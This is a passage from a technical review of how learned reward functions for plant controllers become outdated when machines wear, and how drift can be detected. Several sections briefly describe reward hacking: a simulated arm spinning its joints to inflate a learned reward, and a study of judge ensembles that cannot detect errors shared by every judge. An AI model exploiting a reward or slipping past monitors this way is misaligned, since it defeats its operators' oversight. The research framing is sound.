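The machine then wears until every push leads to a repair. Pushing now earns 3 − 4 = −1 over the cycle, while easing still earns 2, so the controller should ease.

| | Reward learned as partial return | Reward learned as advantage |
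|---|---|---|
| Push | 3 | 0 |
| Ease | 2 | −1 |
| Rest | 0 | 0 |
| Repair | −4 | 0 |
| Worn machine: push, then repair | −1 | 0 |
| Worn machine: ease, then rest | 2 | −1 |

On the worn machine, a controller trained on the partial-return reward chooses to ease, while one trained on the advantage reward keeps pushing and needs a repair every cycle. The advantage reward's value of 0 for repair is still correct, because no other action is available during a repair. Its values for push and ease are out of date, because the advantage of ease is now 0 and that of push is −3.

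The partial-return reward gives the right answer only if repairs appeared in the comparisons. Otherwise the network's score for a repair is extrapolated, and any score above −1 makes the controller push.

Comparing rest with repair helps engineers tell which reward they have learned, because people who judge outcomes would prefer rest 98% of the time, while people who judge decisions would split evenly. Comparing push with ease can't help, because the difference between them is 1 in both columns, so 73% of answers favour push either way.

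Even with the correct model of how people judge, engineers could not learn the penalty for a repair from the old comparisons, because no decision on the old machine led to a repair. If people judge decisions and engineers use the advantage model to infer the underlying reward, the comparisons would look the same whether the penalty was 4 or 400.

### Learning from several versions of the plant

Comparisons from the worn machine can supply the missing penalty for repairs. People who judge decisions respond as if push is worth 1 more than ease on the old machine and 3 less on the worn one. The machines differ only in what follows a push, which is a rest on the old one and a repair on the worn one, so the reward for a repair must be 4 lower than the reward for a rest. The controller can then handle versions of the machine that nobody has judged. If a push results in a repair with probability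 p, it is worth 3 − 4p, while ease is worth 2, so push is better when p is below one quarter.

Varied recordings also help when people judge by partial return. In the earlier pump example, recordings with different amounts of vibration could have determined the reward's weight on vibration.

Earlier studies showed that demonstrations from an expert under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) examines which versions of the dynamics to record when demonstrations are hard to collect. The method first collects demonstrations under each available version in turn. It then estimates which version would reveal most about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain, and selects that version for the next demonstration.

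They tested the method with simulated experts. In one experiment, the versions were 100 mazes with different walls. Choosing mazes by expected information worked as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through them did with 100. This result came from a variant that skipped the initial cycle, which their mathematical guarantee requires.

In another experiment, they learned rewards from 100 demonstrations in small random environments and tested them under 1,000 unseen versions of the dynamics. The versions used for training either all differed from one another by about the same amount or were a mix of similar and unusual ones. The table shows the largest loss, measured against the expert's performance.

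| How the 100 demonstrations were chosen | Equally different versions | Mixture of versions |
|---|---|---|
| All from one version | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Cycling through ten versions | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Most informative of ten, no initial cycle | 0.029 | 0.126 |

When the versions were equally different, nearly all of the improvement came from using more than one. Careful selection mattered more with the mixture, where cycling through the versions used demonstrations on some that added little new information.

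The selection rule often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert then moved at random, which showed that it valued all the reachable cells equally. By analogy, recordings of a faulty plant may be useful even when the plant can't do its job.

Villin and colleagues also proved that if none of the recorded versions reveals some part of the reward, more demonstrations cannot remove errors in that part. Their study covers only environments small enough for a computer to list every state, with rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Varied dynamics should also help when people compare decisions, because their answers then depend on the same long-run values, but the fivefold saving may not carry over to comparisons.

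*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) learns a reward from a person's comparisons. The method keeps a range of plausible reward weights, selects several very different sets, and plans a path for each. It then searches for a simulated environment in which the person's choice between two of those paths would reveal the most about the weights. The environments varied in the wind acting on a lunar lander, the positions of objects on a table, and the road surfaces for a delivery robot. Of these, the wind is closest to a change in a plant's dynamics.

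With simulated users, the correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.998 for the lander, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for the roads. A method confined to one environment levelled off at about 0.6. When 25 people each answered six questions per task, the median correlation was 0.97 for the table and 0.78 for the roads, compared with 0.51 and 0.38 for the single-environment method.

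The experimenters told participants which behaviour to prefer, so the study measured how well the method recovered a known preference. Tung and colleagues calculated the correlations over a range of feature values but did not measure how well controllers performed after a change in dynamics. The reward was also a weighted sum of features the designers had chosen, so there was much less to identify than with a neural network.

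An engineer could apply the same idea before a plant ages by simulating worn bearings or a larger pump and asking operators to compare the results. This would help only if the simulator predicted the effects of wear well enough for operators to see what would matter to them.

When several rewards still fit the data, engineers can choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across those rewards, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Suppose a repair on the worn machine could cost anything from 0 to 10. Always pushing could earn up to 9 less per cycle than the best choice, while always easing could earn at most 1 less, so easing is safer. Lazzati and Metelli list planning under different dynamics as one use of this approach, but their algorithm only estimates how strongly the unknown reward favours one given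 policy over another. If even the safest choice could lose too much, they recommend collecting more feedback.

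## What happened when learned rewards met changed conditions?

Several research groups have kept a learned reward fixed while changing the machine, its surroundings or the controller. Nearly all worked in simulation and used a formula, usually called the true reward, in place of people's judgement. They used this formula to measure how well a controller trained on the learned reward performed.

### Damaged space robots

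The damaged space robots studied by Orsula and colleagues are the closest case to an ageing plant. Each robot had a world model, a set of neural networks that predicted the results of its actions. An encoder compressed the sensor readings into a short list of numbers, and a dynamics network combined these with a memory of earlier steps to predict what would come next. A reward predictor calculated a score from the compressed readings and the memory. The controller trained on these predictions instead of on the robot.

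Orsula and colleagues first trained all these parts together for 20 million steps, while varying gravity, friction and other physical properties. They then damaged the robots, froze the encoder and the reward predictor, and updated only the dynamics network and the controller. They tested three faults:

- A rover's front-right wheel locked, so it could neither roll nor steer.
- A spacecraft lost three of its 12 thrusters.
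- A robot arm's screwdriver bent 15 degrees out of line at its mounting.

Each robot had 60 minutes of simulated operation to adapt, or 90,000 control steps for the rover, 36,000 for the spacecraft and 180,000 for the arm. The original controllers failed at all three tasks after the damage. With the frozen predictor, the robots recovered and then declined, and in all three tasks they did worse than robots that still received the true reward. Each result comes from three random seeds, and the paper gives learning curves but no table of scores.

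Orsula and colleagues attribute the decline to drift in the robot's internal representation, which includes its memory of earlier steps. The network that produces this memory kept changing while the predictor stayed frozen. This is plausible, but they did not measure the drift. They also did not let an undamaged robot keep updating against the frozen predictor, so the updating alone, rather than the damage, may have caused the decline.

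The decline was visible only because the simulator kept measuring true progress. Engineers who relied on the frozen predictor in a real plant would have no such measurement for deciding when to stop adapting.

The simulator's step-by-step rewards gave the predictor much richer information than people's comparisons would. The predictor's data also covered a wide range of physical conditions before the damage, whereas most plants' records cover only a few. But a reward computed directly from the plant's sensor readings would avoid this kind of drift, because retraining the dynamics model would not change the reward's inputs.

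### A four-legged robot with two bad legs

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested whether a reward learned on an undamaged robot could teach a damaged one to move. They inferred the reward from expert demonstrations instead of comparisons. The demonstrations showed a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, running forwards. They then shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs and trained a new controller on the old reward.

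In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the disabled joints were about 150 times harder to move than the others, which is much more severe damage than ordinary wear would cause.

When the reward depended only on the robot's state, the damaged ant learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs. It scored 130 on average over five runs, compared with 316 for a controller trained on the true reward. A controller trained to imitate the healthy ant scored −59. A rival method that also limited the reward to states scored −43, so that limit was not enough by itself.

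Rewards that also depended on actions did worse in the other tests. In a maze, they made the controller keep following its old route after a wall had moved to block it. In small random environments with 16 states, the learned reward was a version of the advantage. When the dynamics changed, the best policy for that reward did only slightly better than random actions. This supports the earlier deduction that an advantage learned on the old plant preserves the old plant's behaviour, though here the advantage was learned from demonstrations rather than preferences.

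The ant's score may be hard to reproduce, because *f-IRL* (2020) repeated the test with Fu and colleagues' code and could not match their reported performance. Its own method also taught the damaged ant to crawl, though. A reward based only on the state can't penalise a high feed rate or heavy power use unless a sensor reading records it.

### A replacement arm

*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that resembles a retrofit. The team learned a reward from videos of one robot arm, a Franka, pushing two objects together into a goal area. A formula supplied the preferences by ranking 150 sets of three videos. The team then froze the reward and used it to train a controller for a different arm, a Kuka.

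They compared two methods of using the rankings. The standard method trains a network to score each image directly. Their own method trains a network to recognise which videos are alike in the ways that matter to the person, then scores a new video by its similarity to a good demonstration.

| Reward | Correlation with true reward, Franka | Correlation with true reward, Kuka |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.38 | 0.31 |
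| Similarity to a demonstration | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Both correlations fell on the new arm, the Kuka, but controllers trained on the similarity reward still succeeded about as often as those trained on the true reward. Controllers trained on the standard reward rarely succeeded on either arm. Their failure on the Kuka is not evidence that changing arms made the standard reward invalid, because it was already inadequate on the original arm, the Franka.

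The standard network's output depended heavily on the arm and the background in the image, while the other network's output depended mainly on the objects and the goal area. Replacing the arm therefore changed little of what the second network's output depended on.

In a simpler simulation, Tian and colleagues replaced a short pushing stick with a longer one that kept objects together better. The success rate rose from about 60% to 80% under the old reward. An old reward can therefore still work with better equipment, at least when the equipment makes the same task easier.

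Engineers who know what the replacement will be can also choose preference questions to suit it. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) tested this with two simulated robot arms that bring a spoon to a patient. Questions about the first arm produced a more accurate reward for the second arm when they were chosen to be informative about the second arm than when they were chosen in the usual way.

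### Wrong scores that still led to good behaviour

A reward's scores can change a great deal without harming the controller. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid world, where an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. The network learned from the true rewards, which is easier than learning from comparisons.

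The agent covered the goal when it reached it, so the reward network learned to give a score near 1 when no goal was visible and near 0 when one was. When Michaud and colleagues erased the goal from the image, the score rose to almost 1 even though the agent had not reached the goal.

The researchers then added a second goal. One goal always stayed visible, so reaching the other earned a score of about 0 instead of 1. But every other position scored slightly below 0, so reaching a goal still scored highest. New controllers trained on these scores did almost as well as those trained on the true reward.

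Michaud and colleagues also described, but did not test, a change that would make the reward fail. If the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, the controller would head for that object.

Something similar happened in the video game Seaquest, where the learned reward relied on the on-screen score. Hiding the score made the reward much noisier, but a controller trained on it still scored 540, or 58% of what the true reward achieved. With the score visible, the controller scored 712, or 41%. A sudden change in a reward's output is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the reward has become stale.

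### Failures on an unchanged machine

A learned reward can also fail when the machine stays the same and only the controller is new. Engineers usually train the controller and the reward together, with people comparing recordings of the latest controller after each round of training. McKinney and colleagues tested what happens when the finished reward is used to train a new controller from scratch, as engineers might have to do after a major change to a plant.

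On the running robot described earlier, new controllers did worse when the original controller had trained for longer. This result comes from ten rewards at each setting. Each reward was learned from 2,000 comparisons and used to train five new controllers.

A second test used a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned rewards for staying in the inner room. When the reward was a single network, some new controllers did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse. These single networks sometimes gave very high scores to places that the original controller had rarely visited. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new controller did at least as well as its original.

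The original controllers performed about the same with one network or five, so their performance did not reveal the fault. Engineers could run the retraining test in a simulator while the plant is still in good condition. If the reward passes then but fails after the plant changes, the change is a more likely cause.

Tien and colleagues found that a learned reward can also fail despite high accuracy on comparisons. They studied causal confusion, in which a network relies on something that merely accompanies good behaviour in the recordings. Their three tasks included the feeding robot from the earlier examples.

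| Task | Unseen pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun it instead of moving to the target. Fast joint movement had been slightly more common in good recordings, so the network gave speed a small positive score. The controller then spun the arm far faster than in any recording, which produced a large reward.

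The reaching robot improved greatly when Tien and colleagues removed joint speeds and other irrelevant inputs. In the scratching task, the robot improved when they added a single input recording whether it had scratched successfully, even though the network could in principle have worked this out from its other inputs. These results complicate the choice of sensors for a plant, because leaving out vibration can hide a problem that people care about, but every extra reading gives the network another chance to learn a false pattern.

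Better-chosen comparisons reduce the problem but don't reliably remove it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* tested a method that picks the recordings most informative about the reward and ranks them from best to worst. Three of the six grid-world test tasks changed after training. In one, the goal was nearly always in the same place during training but could be elsewhere in the test. The method raised the average return on that task from 3.5 to 7.2 but barely changed the results on the other two changed tasks. In all three, the change was to the target's position or appearance, not to the dynamics.

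### Language models that outgrow their reward

Training a controller can also move its behaviour into a range where the reward no longer separates good from bad. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, studied this in a seven-billion-parameter language model. They generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts and compared the learned reward's scores for them. The two scores moved closer together as training progressed.

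Training changed the model's answers until they no longer resembled those in the original comparisons, even though the people and the prompts stayed the same. Retraining a plant's controller can have the same effect, but a worn bearing or a faulty sensor also changes the environment in which the controller acts.

Closer scores do not necessarily mean the reward has become worse. Similar answers should receive similar scores, and Dou and colleagues also found that ordinary training made the model's answers less varied. They did not compare the reward's rankings of the new answers with people's judgements.

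MetaRM tries to restore the differences between the reward's scores for new answers without collecting new comparisons. At each step, it makes a trial adjustment to the reward that widens those differences. It then calculates how the adjusted reward should change to fit the old comparisons better, and applies that correction to the original reward. Old comparisons that also help to separate the new answers therefore have more influence.

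After one round of MetaRM and retraining, human judges compared the model's answers to 100 helpfulness prompts with its answers from before any reward training, and preferred the newer answers on 44% of prompts. That share rose to 69% after three rounds and fell to 65% after the fourth. On summaries, it peaked at 77% in the fourth round and fell to 69% in the fifth. The gains suggest that many of the wider score gaps favored the better answer, but the later declines suggest that old comparisons can support only limited further training.

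Widening the reward gaps would not help the pump with worn bearings. Its reward already separates fast running from slow running clearly but ranks them in the wrong order, and nothing in the old comparisons would reverse that ranking.

### Changes that affect what people want

Old rewards tended to work on changed machines when they scored the result of the task, such as where the ant had moved or where the objects ended up. Rewards that depended on actions, joint speeds or a shifting internal representation were more likely to fail. This pattern comes from a few simulations, but it is a reason to base a plant's reward more on outcomes such as water temperature than on valve positions, where possible.

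The experiments may make outcome-based rewards look safer than they are, because the true reward stayed the same after each machine changed. Operators of a rover with a locked wheel might want it to drive slower to protect the other wheels, but Orsula and colleagues kept the original objective. Nobody tested a case like the worn pump, where damage makes people care about something that never varied in the old recordings. The faults also appeared suddenly, and nobody asked people to judge a changed machine's behavior.

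A direct test would train four controllers, using either the old reward or a new one fitted to fresh comparisons, on either the original plant or the worn one. People would then compare the two controllers trained on each plant. If they preferred the new reward's controller on the worn plant but not on the original, the old reward probably became invalid as the plant wore. If they preferred it on both plants, the old reward was probably faulty from the start.

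## What can be detected without asking people?

Training several controllers and asking people to compare them is too slow to repeat every week. With far less effort, engineers can search the plant's recordings for changes that might have made the reward outdated. The recordings show whether the plant or its readings have changed, but not whether people would still agree with the reward.

### False alarms and detection delay

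A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed, and the detection delay is the time from a real change to the alarm. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) defines the false-alarm rate as 1 divided by the average time to the first alarm on a plant that never changes. A monitor that averages 10,000 steps before its first false alarm therefore has a rate of 0.0001.

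The two quantities trade off against each other, as a procedure from 1954 called CUSUM (cumulative sum) shows. It needs one model of the unchanged plant, p₀, and one of the changed plant, p₁. At each step it calculates how much better the second model explains what just happened, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

L = ln( p₁(new data) / p₀(new data) )

W = max(0, previous W + L)

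Before the change, L is negative on average and W stays near zero. After the change, L is positive on average, so W climbs until it passes a threshold h and triggers the alarm. Setting h = ln(1/α) keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α, and the worst-case average delay is roughly h divided by the average L after the change.

For a false-alarm rate of 0.0001 per step, the threshold h is 9.2. A change that adds 0.5 per step takes about 18 steps to detect, while one that adds 0.05 takes about 184. Allowing only one false alarm per 100 million steps would double both delays. Early wear is usually a small change, so it is slow to detect.

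### Errors of a dynamics model

A dynamics model fitted to the old plant predicts what the old plant would have done. The gap between its prediction and the actual result is called a residual, and it should grow when actions start to have different consequences. Domberg and Schildbach, in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, calculate two residuals, each averaged over the next 15 steps:

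observation residual = average of |predicted reading − actual reading|

reward residual = average of |predicted reward − actual reward|

The method also averages the observation residual over all the robot's readings. It raises an alarm when either residual is more than three standard deviations from its recent mean, then retrains the world model and the controller on data collected after the alarm.

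In the walker test described earlier, the reward residual rose as soon as the joint was damaged. The observation residual varied from run to run, because damage to some joints barely affected the gait. The second test used a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal. Domberg and Schildbach cut the top speed of the three actuators in its right hind leg to a third, and the robot began to trip and sometimes fall. The drop in reward exposed the fault, and the gait stabilised after about four minutes of retraining. In one run the residuals never settled, and the method stopped retraining.

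The third test used a physical one-tenth-scale car with a controller trained in simulation. The observation residual rose sharply as soon as the car started driving on the real track, and the reward fell soon afterwards. After the car had adapted, the experimenters put socks on its rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car sometimes spun in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average observation residual barely changed. The error in the car's turning rate had risen sharply, but averaging it with the errors in the other readings hid the rise.

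Checking each reading separately would probably have caught the socks, but with more false alarms. A normally distributed residual strays beyond three standard deviations about once in 370 checks, so with ten independent readings, at least one would do so about once in 37 checks. Domberg and Schildbach do not report false-alarm rates.

The reward was useful in these tests because it was an independent measurement. A fixed rule gave the car points for forward speed and took points away for hitting the track boundary, so spinning lowered the reward regardless of what the world model had learned. A plant with a learned reward has no such measurement. Its "actual" reward is only the learned reward r applied to the actual readings, so the residual becomes

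|r(predicted readings) − r(actual readings)|

Both terms come from the same function, so the residual can show that the readings were unexpected but not that r ranks them wrongly, as it does on the pump with worn bearings. This is a deduction from the formula, not an experimental result.

Domberg and Schildbach also use the reward to judge whether retraining has worked. If the reward is out of date, the plant could pass that check while its behaviour gets worse. Records such as rejected batches or unplanned stops would be a safer check because they do not depend on the learned reward.

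### Detecting change points with several models

CUSUM needs a model of the changed plant, which engineers rarely have in advance. Alegre and colleagues avoid this problem by building a library of dynamics models, each with its own policy, as the robot runs. They keep a running total for each model and one more for "none of these". An observation counts towards "none of these" if it lies more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the current model's prediction. When a model's total passes the threshold, the robot switches to that model and its policy, and when the "none of these" total passes it, the robot starts a new model and policy.

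The test used a simulated running robot with joint faults, a headwind and changes of target speed. The totals crossed the threshold within a few steps of a joint fault or a new target speed. When an earlier condition returned, the robot reused the old model and policy, which would suit a plant whose behaviour changes with the seasons. The method did not treat the headwind as a new condition, because the wind hardly changed the dynamics and one policy worked well with or without it.

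The new target speed was a change of goal. The method detected it because the simulator started to return different rewards, and the method's models predicted rewards as well as readings. A frozen learned reward would stay the same when people's priorities changed, so the same method would miss that change.

*Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar, 2019) looks for changes directly in samples of states and rewards. This needs no dynamics model, but it requires knowing the pattern of changes in advance. More recent work uses a single world model. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's predicted states with the observed ones, and *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) applies CUSUM to the model's prediction loss.

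Yang measures how many standard deviations the loss is above its recent average, subtracts 0.5, and adds the result to a running total. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds 8. If the loss jumps by three standard deviations and stays there, each new value adds 2.5, so the fourth value triggers the alarm. When Yang doubled gravity for a simulated walker, the alarm sounded 200 to 1,000 frames later in three runs, with no false alarms before the change.

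The recent average covers the last 100 loss values, or about 10,000 frames. It moves with the loss so that ordinary learning does not cause alarms, but it would also hide slow wear, because the loss and its average rise together if a bearing wears over months. Yang leaves gradual drift to future work, and the moving average used by Domberg and Schildbach should have the same weakness. To detect slow wear, engineers also need a fixed reference from when people made their comparisons.

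Monitoring alone cannot detect some faults, however long it continues. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) describes actuators that lose strength while the current controller is not using them. Until something activates the faulty actuator, a damaged plant produces exactly the same data as a healthy one. The paper's method applies short test actions and measures how closely the response matches the one predicted for each possible fault. Engineers could test a standby pump this way before retraining a controller that might rely on it.

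### Comparing new readings with old ones

With a fixed reference, we can test whether today's readings come from the same distribution as the old ones. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) split the training data, a later reference set and the newest data into batches. They measure the distances from the training batches to the reference batches and to the new ones, then use a t-test to check whether the average distances differ. One of their distance measures, the earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if each were a pile of soil.

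The t-test assumes that data points are independent, but plant readings taken seconds apart are not. Unless samples are spaced further apart, the test would raise too many false alarms.

Tan and colleagues also state that unlabelled data can reveal a change in the distribution of a model's inputs but, whichever distance is used, not a change in only the relation between inputs and correct answers. For a learned reward, the input is a pair of segments and the correct answer is the one people prefer, so these tests cannot detect a change in preferences between familiar segments.

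Engineers can also score each new reading by its distance from the old data. Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, did this for a simulated particle accelerator whose controller sets the strength of 22 magnets. A neural network compresses each beam profile, which has 16,000 values, into a list of three numbers, z. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then

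d² = (z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m)

where m is the average of z over the old data and Σ is its covariance. Dividing by the covariance makes a given deviation count for more in directions where the old data varied little.

Saxena and Scheinker gradually moved one magnet up to a metre along the beamline. The distance score rose from about 2–4 to about 5–6, although the network saw only the beam and not the magnet's position. When the score exceeds a threshold, the learned controller hands over to a slower method that adjusts the magnets by trial and error. Lowering the threshold makes this switch happen earlier. Saxena and Scheinker do not report how often a given threshold would cause false alarms.

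This method uses a fixed reference, so it can detect slow drift that a moving average would absorb. To monitor a learned reward, the reference should be the segments that people compared rather than all of the plant's records, because a state can be common in those records and still appear in no comparison.

### Unfamiliar inputs to language-model rewards

Most research on whether a reward model's inputs resemble its training data concerns language models. In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), LeVine, Pikus and colleagues took a reward model trained to judge English summaries and translated its inputs into French, Spanish and German. The model chose the preferred summary 72.3% of the time in English, 70.3% when only the source texts were translated, 65.7% when only the summaries were, and 64.4% when both were.

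They also replaced, added or deleted random words. When they changed only a few words, the model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence. Confidence fell to match accuracy only when the text was badly garbled. If rewards for plants behave similarly, a plant that has drifted slightly may be more likely to get confident wrong scores than one that has changed completely.

To detect unfamiliar text, LeVine and colleagues used the energy score, −ln(e^a + e^b), where a and b are the rewards for the two summaries. Higher values are supposed to mean less familiar text. When an English pair was compared with a pair in which both parts were translated, the score was higher for the translated pair 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This score would be hard to use on a plant because low rewards produce high energy, so a familiar plant that was running badly would look unfamiliar.

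Newer methods use the reward network's internal features. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance between a language model's answers before and after reward training to flag answers that exploit the reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Larger errors by this second network serve as a warning that an answer is unusual. Training it requires no preference labels, so engineers could train a similar one on plant recordings.

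### Disagreement between reward networks

When engineers average an ensemble of networks, as in the penicillin reward, the spread of the networks' scores is another warning signal. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of measuring uncertainty in language-model rewards, calculates it as the standard deviation

u = √( Σ (rₖ − r̄)² / (K − 1) )

where rₖ is the score from network k, r̄ is the average score and K is the number of networks. The ensemble is confident about a pair if the ranges r̄ ± βu for the two answers do not overlap, where β is a chosen multiplier. *RewardUQ* counts how often each method is confident and wrong. The size of the model and its starting point affected performance most.

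Because a learned reward has no natural zero, two networks can rank every segment identically while one scores everything 5 points higher. Engineers should therefore compare the networks' score differences between segments, or add a training term that centres each pair's scores on zero, as *RewardUQ* does.

Disagreement between the networks should be most useful when a plant reaches new states, where the old comparisons hardly constrain the networks and their scores can diverge. But disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the networks share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved this for groups of language-model judges in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose each judge's score is the true quality plus an error. If the true quality of some answers were 2 points lower and every judge's error on them 2 points higher, no score would change. The scores alone therefore cannot distinguish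 a good answer from one that every judge overrates. On the worn pump, for example, every network that lacks vibration as an input would wrongly favour running fast.

Distance from the training data and disagreement within a reward ensemble can give opposite warnings. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), language models trained more conservatively gave answers closer to the reward model's training data, but ensemble disagreement on those answers was higher.

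Ensembles of dynamics models have a similar blind spot. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three models to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a block, then changed the conditions in 200 runs. On a slippery floor, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.8 times its usual size, but disagreement between the models fell by 23%. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A lighting change that did not affect the physics raised disagreement by 13%.

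Khan and Šiljak traced this to the models' failure to use motion. Each model received three consecutive images, but removing all signs of motion from them changed the prediction error by only a few percent. The models therefore could not disagree about how the block was sliding. The result comes from one task and three lightly trained models. The ordinary residual doubled on the slippery floor, which is a reason to prefer measured errors to a model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

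### Is it the sensor or the process?

Any of these alarms could come from a faulty instrument rather than a change in the plant. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026) adds a third possibility, that software or a network lost, repeated or altered the reading on its way to the operator. Operators who confuse these causes may send a technician to a working sensor, react to something that did not happen, or discard a real event.

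Many readings in a plant move together. The usual approach is to use principal component analysis to find these shared patterns in data from normal operation, then monitor two numbers. T² measures how far the plant has moved along the usual patterns, and the squared prediction error (SPE) measures how far the readings depart from them. If a reactor heats up, its temperature, pressure and cooling flow may all change together, which raises T². If only the temperature reading rises, it no longer fits the others, which raises SPE.

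*Integrated Diagnostic Framework for Process and Sensor Faults in Chemical Industry* also calculates how much each reading contributes to the alarm. In one case SPE exceeded its limit while T² did not, and only one of 52 variables was responsible. Because that variable was a direct measurement, the diagnosis was a faulty sensor in a healthy plant. When a sensor drifted slowly, SPE detected it sooner than T².

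Automatic control makes sensor faults harder to detect. If a temperature sensor begins to read low, the controller adds heat until the reading returns to its target. The reading then looks normal, but the real temperature and the heater power have risen. The extra power may be the only visible sign, and it could also come from a worn heater. A second sensor or a laboratory sample can show which is the cause.

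*Challenges in the Development of Soft Sensors for Bioprocesses* reviews models that estimate hard-to-measure quantities, such as biomass, from easier readings. It recommends validating every reading before a model uses it, and the same precaution makes sense for a learned reward. The review also notes that other substances in the mixture can distort a reading even when the sensor works properly. A new raw material could therefore change what a biomass reading means.

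A lasting alarm does not always indicate a fault. *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) uses one index for where the process is operating and another for how it changes over time. After a step change in cooling-water flow, the first index stayed in alarm while the second returned to normal, because the process had settled at a new operating point. With a real fault, both stayed in alarm. Even a healthy new operating point may still be one that was not covered by the preference comparisons used to train the reward.

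The alarm limits can go out of date too. *Identifiability-Aware, Cost-Aware Triage of Physical Faults and Measurement-Integrity Anomalies* reports that false alarms increase when the noise in the readings drifts, and suggests limits that adjust to operating conditions. Such limits could hide slow wear, as a moving average can.

### Needless alarms and missed changes

The table shows which signals can detect each way a reward can become wrong. Its entries are deduced from how each signal works, not from tests.

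| What changes | Dynamics-model errors | Distance from old readings | Disagreement between reward networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recorded factor varies for the first time | Usually rise | Rises | Rises if the factor is an input to the reward |
| An unrecorded factor begins to matter | Rise only if it affects other readings | Rises only if it affects other readings | Rarely rises |
| A sensor reading changes its meaning | Rise if it stops matching the other readings | May rise | Rarely rises |
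| The plant reaches new states | Usually rise | Rises | Often rises |
| Actions have new consequences in familiar states | Rise | May rise | Rarely rises |
| People's priorities change | No change | No change | No change |

Engineers should expect many alarms for changes that don't affect how behaviours should be ranked. The sticking valve from the earlier example would increase the dynamics model's errors while the reward stayed valid. A new lamp above a camera can make every image unfamiliar without affecting the machine. If each alarm leads to a round of comparisons that only confirms the old reward, engineers will be tempted to raise the alarm threshold, and they would then take longer to notice a change that does make the reward invalid.

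The opposite error occurs when an outcome stays the same but experts' preference for it changes. Suppose the penicillin plant installs a new filter downstream of the reactor, and the filter clogs when the liquid contains a lot of biomass. The reactor responds to its feed as before, its sensors are accurate and the controller visits the same states, so none of the signals changes. An expert who used to prefer the segment with more biomass would now choose the one with less, but engineers will not learn this from the reactor's data.

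## How many new comparisons reveal a stale reward?

To test whether a learned reward is still valid, engineers can record segments on the plant as it is now, ask people to compare them, and count how often people prefer the segment with the higher learned reward. If this agreement rate is well below what it was before the plant changed, the reward is probably stale.

Unlike the alarms in the previous section, this test ignores harmless changes such as the sticking valve. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) argues for alarms like this, which respond only when a change makes a model perform significantly worse.

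The segments have to show different ways of running the plant. If they all come from the current controller, they look alike, and operators' answers give little evidence about whether another way would be better. Someone therefore has to run the pump slowly now and then, or simulate doing so, to give operators a different segment to compare.

### A single test

Suppose the reward agreed with 85% of the old comparisons that engineers had kept out of training, and they want to know whether agreement has fallen to 70%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of catching the fall. The standard formula for the number of comparisons is

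n = ( (1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) )²

where p₀ is 0.85, p₁ is 0.70, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the points of the normal distribution with 5% and 20% beyond them. The result is 42.1, so the test needs about 43 comparisons. The alarm rule is 11 or more disagreements out of 43. An exact calculation gives this rule a 4.9% chance of a false alarm and a 79% chance of catching the fall.

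Smaller falls take far more comparisons to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates. Detecting a fall from 85% to 80% takes about 340 comparisons, or 34 weeks at ten a week, and the plant may have worn further by then.

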